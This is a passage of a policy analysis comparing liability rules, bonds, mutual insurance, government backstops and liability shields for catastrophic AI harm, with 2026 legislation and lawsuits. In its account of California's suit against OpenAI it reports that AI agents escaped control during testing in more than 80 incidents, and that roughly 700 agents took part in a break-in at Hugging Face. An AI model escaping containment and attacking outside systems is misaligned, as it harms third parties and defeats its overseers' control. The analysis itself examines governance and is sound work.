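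The example firm would still lose $6 billion, so the effort would still be worth only $60 million to it. But its rivals would now benefit too. If four equally risky rivals had to share the other $44 billion of harm, the effort would save each of them $110 million in expected payments, or $440 million in total, so they could easily afford to pay the firm the missing $40 million. Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing to outside audits and monitoring each other, with an exemption from competition law if they need one.

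For this to work, rivals must be able to see what a regulator cannot. They know what careful testing involves, but the firm may refuse to show competitors its unreleased models. Each rival may also leave the monitoring to the other three. The rivals may not have enough money to cover the harm either. If each of the four had $6 billion, like the example firm, one catastrophe would bankrupt the whole group and still leave $20 billion of harm unpaid.

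The proposed shares would do little to reward care directly, because they are based on computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size. A developer that skipped its safety tests would owe no more than an equally large one that ran them.

Friedman also sees a danger in letting a developer fail, since it might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might go to less careful companies. Rivals could start paying earlier to keep it in business. But if they took over after the first $3 billion, the example firm would have only $3 billion to lose, and the effort would be worth $30 million to it instead of $60 million. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans, which would restore some of the incentive if the firm later earned enough to repay them.

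### A mutual insurer

Developers facing such bills might decide to insure each other, as many large American law firms do. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for the leading AI companies. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, the same three writers cite the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build with brick.

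Kvist, Dattani and Trout all work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that requires clients to meet a safety standard for AI agents. The company could gain if governments made developers buy insurance or relied on such standards. According to a disclosure in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), Trout finished his 2025 research on the subject before he joined the company.

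A mutual could avoid the price competition that Schwarcz and Wolff blame for the failure of cyber insurance. If it covered all the leading developers, a careless one could not switch to a cheaper insurer. Trout recommends a legal requirement to insure only against catastrophes, designed to encourage a single specialist insurer or mutual to form. He thinks a broad requirement that companies could meet with any cheap policy would do less good.

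A member of a mutual insurer can still have too little incentive to take care. Suppose five members share equally the cost of covering the example firm's $4 billion shortfall. The firm's safety effort reduces the mutual's expected payout by $40 million, but the firm's own share of that saving is only $8 million, so the effort is worth $68 million to it. To raise that to the necessary $100 million, the mutual would have to charge each member for its own risk.

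It could also threaten to expel careless members. If the law required insurance, an expelled developer would have to stop work. If that would cost the example firm $500 million in profits, and skipping the effort raised its chance of expulsion by 20 percentage points, the expected loss of $100 million would be enough to justify the effort. Peer reviewers might be better than government inspectors at noticing that a firm had skipped it.

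They might also be reluctant to act. Five companies that depend on the same techniques could agree on standards that suit them all, or use a review to hold back whichever was ahead. A mutual can be judgment-proof too. One with a $4 billion fund would lose the same amount in a $50 billion disaster as in a $4 billion one, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. NEIL's members are protecting their own power plants, whereas an AI mutual would mostly cover harm to third parties.

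### The government as last insurer

The worst disasters would cost more than any private fund could pay, so several proposals add government backing. CSIS describes a sketch by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues in which private insurance pays roughly the first $500 million and an industry fund pays the next few tens of billions before the government pays anything. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also combines private insurance, an industry fund and federal support, but would use the industry fund for frequent, smaller losses. In a catastrophe, the government would then start paying at a much lower level of losses, and developers would have less reason to police each other.

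CSIS proposes that Congress define the trigger in advance. It cites the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack as a warning. After the attack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a war exclusion applied, with about $1.4 billion at stake, and did not settle until January 2024.

Free government support gives developers less reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues describe the federal programme for terrorism insurance as a plain subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. An earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), proposes that the government cover AI disasters and charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the run's expected harm. If the fee matched the example firm's risk exactly, the firm would pay $1 billion without the effort and $500 million with it, so it would make the effort. Like apocalypse insurance, the fee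 would work even for a disaster that left nobody to collect damages.

To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. People earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents expect 10% of the group to put the risk of a disaster above 1%, and 25% do, those 25% receive a bonus. In theory, people earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most others do too. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so Trout suggests ignoring its answer when setting its own fee. It could also exaggerate the risk from its rivals, so Trout would make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers.

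Trout would use some of the fees to match developers' spending on safety research, with more public money for projects that several developers support. Under the formula he recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million in total, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would receive no public money. This rewards research useful to the whole industry, which no single developer has much reason to fund.

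Trout's sample question for the experts is how likely a disaster is from an AI system trained with a given amount of computing power, and he recommends basing the fee on that amount. This is the plan's weak point, because two developers that used the same computing power would pay the same fee even if only one had tested its system properly. Trout makes much the same criticism of the government's old charges for nuclear plants, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave its owner no reason to run it more safely.

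Such a fee could leave the example firm with less reason to be careful than it has now. The government would pay the victims, so the firm would no longer lose its $6 billion after a catastrophe, and safety effort would save it nothing. The fee would discourage large training runs, which might still reduce the danger. To reward care, the experts would have to estimate each developer's risk separately, and they would need access to its test results and incident records.

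## Liability law and where contingent payments fit

Liability applies whether or not a regulator adds a bond, a fund or a prize, so a contingent payment is worth adding only where the threat of a lawsuit gives the firm too little incentive to prevent harm.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability, under which victims sue after harm occurs, with regulation, under which a public authority sets and enforces safety rules before any occurs.

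Liability works well when firms know more than officials about their risks and the cost of reducing them. A poorly informed official may demand too much of one firm and too little of another. A firm that expects to pay for harm can instead use its own knowledge to decide which precautions to take. AI developers know far more about their models than officials do. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts act only after somebody is harmed, while inspectors must check every firm every year.

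Regulation works better than liability when the harm could exceed what the firm can pay, or when the firm might never face a lawsuit. Victims may not sue if each has lost only a little, if the harm appears years later, or if nobody can trace its source. All of these problems could arise with AI. For example, a court might struggle to decide how much a model's advice contributed to a terrorist attack.

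Shavell concluded that liability and regulation usually work best together. He also argued that obeying the rules should not automatically protect a firm from lawsuits, since the firm would then have no reason to do more than the rules require.

A bond has some of the advantages of each. The firm can still choose how to prevent harm, but the regulator holds the money in advance and may not need a victim to sue. Suppose the victims of a catastrophe have an even chance of proving that the example firm caused it. The firm then expects to lose $3 billion after a catastrophe, half of its $6 billion, and the safety effort is worth $30 million to it. If $2 billion of its money is in a bond that the regulator can take without a lawsuit, the firm expects to lose the bond plus half of the remaining $4 billion, or $4 billion in total. The effort is then worth $40 million to it.

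A bond posted from a firm's own assets can give the firm more to lose, but only if a court might otherwise not take those assets. The regulator also needs an easier case to prove than the victims do, or better access to the firm's records. Otherwise it will fail to collect the bond as often as the victims fail to win damages.

### Three legal roles for a bond

A law that requires a bond must specify how the bond affects victims' lawsuits. The bond could secure a court's judgment, so that victims collect from it first and then pursue the firm for the rest. It could replace ordinary liability, limiting victims to the bond. Or it could be a separate penalty that the firm forfeits to the state, without reducing what it owes victims.

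The table shows each arrangement for a $2 billion bond that the example firm posts from its own assets. It assumes that liability is strict, that lawsuits are certain, and that the state collects its penalty before victims are paid. The value of the effort counts only the $50 billion catastrophe.

| Role of the bond | Firm loses in the catastrophe | Victims of the catastrophe receive | Value of the effort to the firm | Firm loses in a $1 billion accident |
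|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | $6 billion | $6 billion | $60 million | $1 billion |
| Security for a judgment | $6 billion | $6 billion | $60 million | $1 billion |
| Replacement for liability | $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Separate penalty | $6 billion | $4 billion | $60 million | $3 billion |

Replacing liability with the bond is the worst choice for the catastrophe, because it protects $4 billion that the firm would otherwise lose. Funding the bond with new money does not necessarily solve this. If the owners added a $4 billion bond, they would have $10 billion at stake under either of the other arrangements, and the effort would be worth the $100 million it costs. But if that bond replaced liability, they could lose only the bond, and the effort would be worth $40 million, less than with no bond.

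A separate penalty increases what the firm stands to lose only if the firm would have money left after paying its victims. It therefore triples the firm's cost for the smaller accident. For the catastrophe, it adds no deterrence and takes $2 billion from the victims, though a legislature could prevent that loss by letting victims collect first. Separate penalties are better suited to conduct that comes before any serious harm, such as hiding an incident or launching without a certificate.

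### Legal protection as a reward

A liability shield protects a firm from some lawsuits if the firm meets stated conditions. This makes it a contingent reward in the form of legal protection instead of cash. It costs the treasury nothing, but victims lose the damages they would have collected.

If a certifier could tell perfectly whether a firm had made the safety effort, and a certificate shielded the firm from all liability, the shield would give the same incentive as a perfectly accurate negligence rule. The certifier would do the court's job in advance. The effort would be worth $120 million to the example firm, twice as much as under strict liability alone.

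The value of the shield depends on what the firm could have paid without it.

| Firm's assets | Value of the effort under strict liability | Value of the effort with a perfect shield |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| $6 billion | $60 million | $120 million |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |

The start-up in the first row would not spend $100 million to escape claims that could cost it at most $100 million and probably never will. A shield against catastrophic liability protects a start-up from bills it could not have paid. The richest firm would make the effort even without a shield. A perfect shield therefore changes the decision only for firms with between $5 billion and $10 billion.

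The shield quickly loses its advantage when the certifier makes mistakes. The inspection described earlier passes 80% of careful firms and 40% of careless ones. With that inspection, the example firm expects to lose $72 million if it is careless and $12 million if it is careful, so the effort is worth $60 million, the same as without a shield. If careless firms learn to pass 70% of the time, the effort is worth only $24 million, and the shield makes the firm less careful than ordinary strict liability would.

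### The law in December 2026

California's main law on advanced AI is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. If the example firm promised its $100 million effort and then skipped it, the penalty for that one violation, even if certain, would be far less than the cost of the effort. The firm also writes its own framework, so it could promise less. The act does not require insurance or a bond.

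The European Union's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems. Injured people must show that a product was defective and caused their harm, but not that its maker was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely. The directive also removes the old option for countries to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at no less than €70 million.

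The directive deals with the difficulty of winning a lawsuit more than with a firm's ability to pay. It does not require developers to carry insurance, though it lets countries use compensation schemes when the responsible company is insolvent. Only individuals can claim under the directive, for losses such as injury, damage to private property and the destruction of personal data, so a company like Hugging Face would have to rely on other law.

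A second European proposal, the AI liability directive, would have helped people and companies suing over careless conduct by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system to do harm. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, after concluding that agreement was unlikely. The directive would not have required insurance either, but the Commission would have had to review later whether insurance was needed.

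California came close to adopting a liability shield for AI developers. An early version of SB 813 would have created private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature's summary of the final law, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), does not mention this presumption.

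Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, along with a bill requiring a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a system for choosing "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks. The system is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's author. BSA, a software trade group that opposed both bills, welcomed August amendments clarifying that developers can release a model without hiring a verifier.

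OpenAI supported both bills. Without the presumption, a developer that passes an assessment gains a better reputation and perhaps useful evidence for a future trial. That is a much smaller reward than the original bill offered, but victims keep their rights if a verifier is too lenient.

### Competing proposals in the United States

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On October 9, his AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

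Shavell's points about knowledge and administrative cost support this approach. However, legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who gave an AI agent its instructions. A developer that cannot predict what it would owe may take too little care or drop useful products out of caution.

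Two proposals in Congress address who is liable for harm caused by AI. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties who have been harmed to sue developers for damages (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*; Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would go further for hacking, making both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Criminal penalties could matter to executives whose company could not pay a large award.

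The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, has written a model bill for state legislatures. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make developers strictly liable if a frontier model caused any of the following:

- 100 deaths
- 500 serious injuries or illnesses
- more than $1 billion of property damage within a year
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

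Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that the model was defective. The institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims could not realistically prove either, because the companies hold the evidence. This argument is strong when applied to large developers, which would know that they had to pay. The example firm, however, has more reason to be careful under an accurate negligence rule than under strict liability, so the ARCH Act would strengthen its incentive only if victims would otherwise fail to prove carelessness more than half the time.

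The institute says that no victim or insurer could absorb harm on this scale. Many developers could not absorb it either, yet the bill does not require them to show that they can pay. It does let victims recover the full amount from either developer when one builds on the other's model. It also makes a parent company liable if it has day-to-day authority over how its subsidiary develops or releases models. But the bill exempts passive investors, so a rich parent could avoid liability by staying out of its subsidiary's safety decisions, even though its supervision might have helped.

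Illinois's SB 3444 uses similar thresholds for the opposite purpose. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers from liability for critical harms, including 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published safety and transparency reports.

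OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. It said the bill focuses on the most serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology, and it warned against a patchwork of conflicting state laws. A developer may also be unwilling to release a useful model if one disaster could bankrupt it.

The drawback is that the shield can also protect a developer that is careless but not reckless. Suppose the example firm publishes the required reports but skips the safety effort, and a court would not consider that reckless. The firm has the shield with or without the effort, so making the effort would not reduce what it owes. Oddly, the threshold also means that a careless but not reckless developer could owe $900 million for an accident that did $900 million of damage, but nothing for one that did $1 billion.

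In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes making developers do more to earn protection from liability. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body ignored violations, the government could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier.

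Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone, whose suppliers generally do not pay for crimes their customers commit. He also objects that juries without technical expertise would set the first safety standards, and that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims. These arguments are strongest for ordinary misuse, where developers face many claims and have little control over what customers do, and weaker for a catastrophe that a developer could have made less likely by testing its model properly.

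The proposal keeps developers liable for their own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from internal testing and harms outsiders, so his liability shield would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

One variant in his paper would limit the shield to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. This could work much better for firms that cannot pay for a catastrophe. Suppose the example firm expects $150 million in ordinary misuse claims, and a certificate would remove them all. If the effort makes the firm 40 percentage points more likely to pass, as with the inspection above, it saves the firm an expected $60 million in those claims. The firm also remains liable for a catastrophe, which makes the effort worth another $60 million, and the total of $120 million is more than the effort costs. The reward works because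 it cancels claims the firm would have paid, but people harmed by ordinary misuse lose that compensation.

Anthropic has also presented a bill to lawmakers (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was too imprecise and would be rewritten. The scope of the final override could matter more for liability than the rest of the bill, because most American tort law is state law.

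| Proposal | Main effect on liability | Insurance, bond or other proof of ability to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Relies on existing law | Not required |
| CLAIM Act | Makes it easier to sue developers | Unclear |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Adds criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents | Unclear |
| ARCH Act | Adds strict liability for catastrophes | Not required |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Shields developers from some catastrophic claims | Not among the reported conditions |
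| Ball's certification | Shields certified developers from claims over misuse | Not required |
| Anthropic's draft | Would override some state laws | Not among the reported terms |

The proposals mostly concern who can sue and what they must prove. A legislature could combine any of them with an insurance requirement or a bond. For example, it could offer a liability shield only to developers that had set aside a certain sum for victims. If the example firm's owners added $4 billion and the law then capped its liability at $10 billion, the cap would not reduce what victims of the $50 billion catastrophe received, because the firm would have no more than $10 billion to pay them.

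### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in will test how far existing law applies when an incident reveals a serious danger but does limited damage. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's two main legal entities. Hugging Face had found that the attackers accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A claim for Hugging Face's own losses might therefore be small.

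Bonta does not have to rely on those losses. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which would violate California's Unfair Competition Law. He also argues that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

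OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They would total $3.5 million if it counted the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, and $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The smaller sums would hardly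 affect a large developer's decisions, and the largest would depend on what OpenAI had told its customers, not on how dangerous its tests were.

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. That could be a large sum, but internal tests do not earn money directly. The state would have to show which later profits came from testing without enough safeguards, or from misleading customers about those safeguards.

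A court order could have more effect than the penalties. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged violations and remove the danger to the public. Such an order could require closer monitoring or better isolation of test systems, regardless of how much the company can pay. But a judge would have to decide what safe testing involves, and Shavell thought firms usually understand that kind of technical question better than the state.

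The case has shown that investigators can learn more than a company has published. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators. But Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A regulator trying to collect a bond would face the same resistance unless the firm had agreed, when it posted the bond, to open its records.

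If the court accepts the nuisance claim, a state could act against dangerous testing before anyone suffers a large loss. This would partly solve the problem of harms that nobody sues over, without the huge punitive damages that Weil proposes for near misses. If the court rejects the claim, California could still win its case over the misleading statements, but a developer might avoid that kind of liability by promising less.

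Four nonprofits filed a related suit on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. In the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they rely on the same state law but request court orders instead of damages. A victory could restrict what the companies do, but it would not compensate the victims of a later catastrophe.

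Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over its consumer chatbot. Boone reports that they accuse the company of hurting children and giving adults dangerous medical advice, among other harms. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states coordinated the suits but filed them separately, and that many of the claims resemble ones Meta had recently settled. Liability is better suited to harms like these because they happen often enough for courts to develop standards, and the company is more likely to be able to pay each award.
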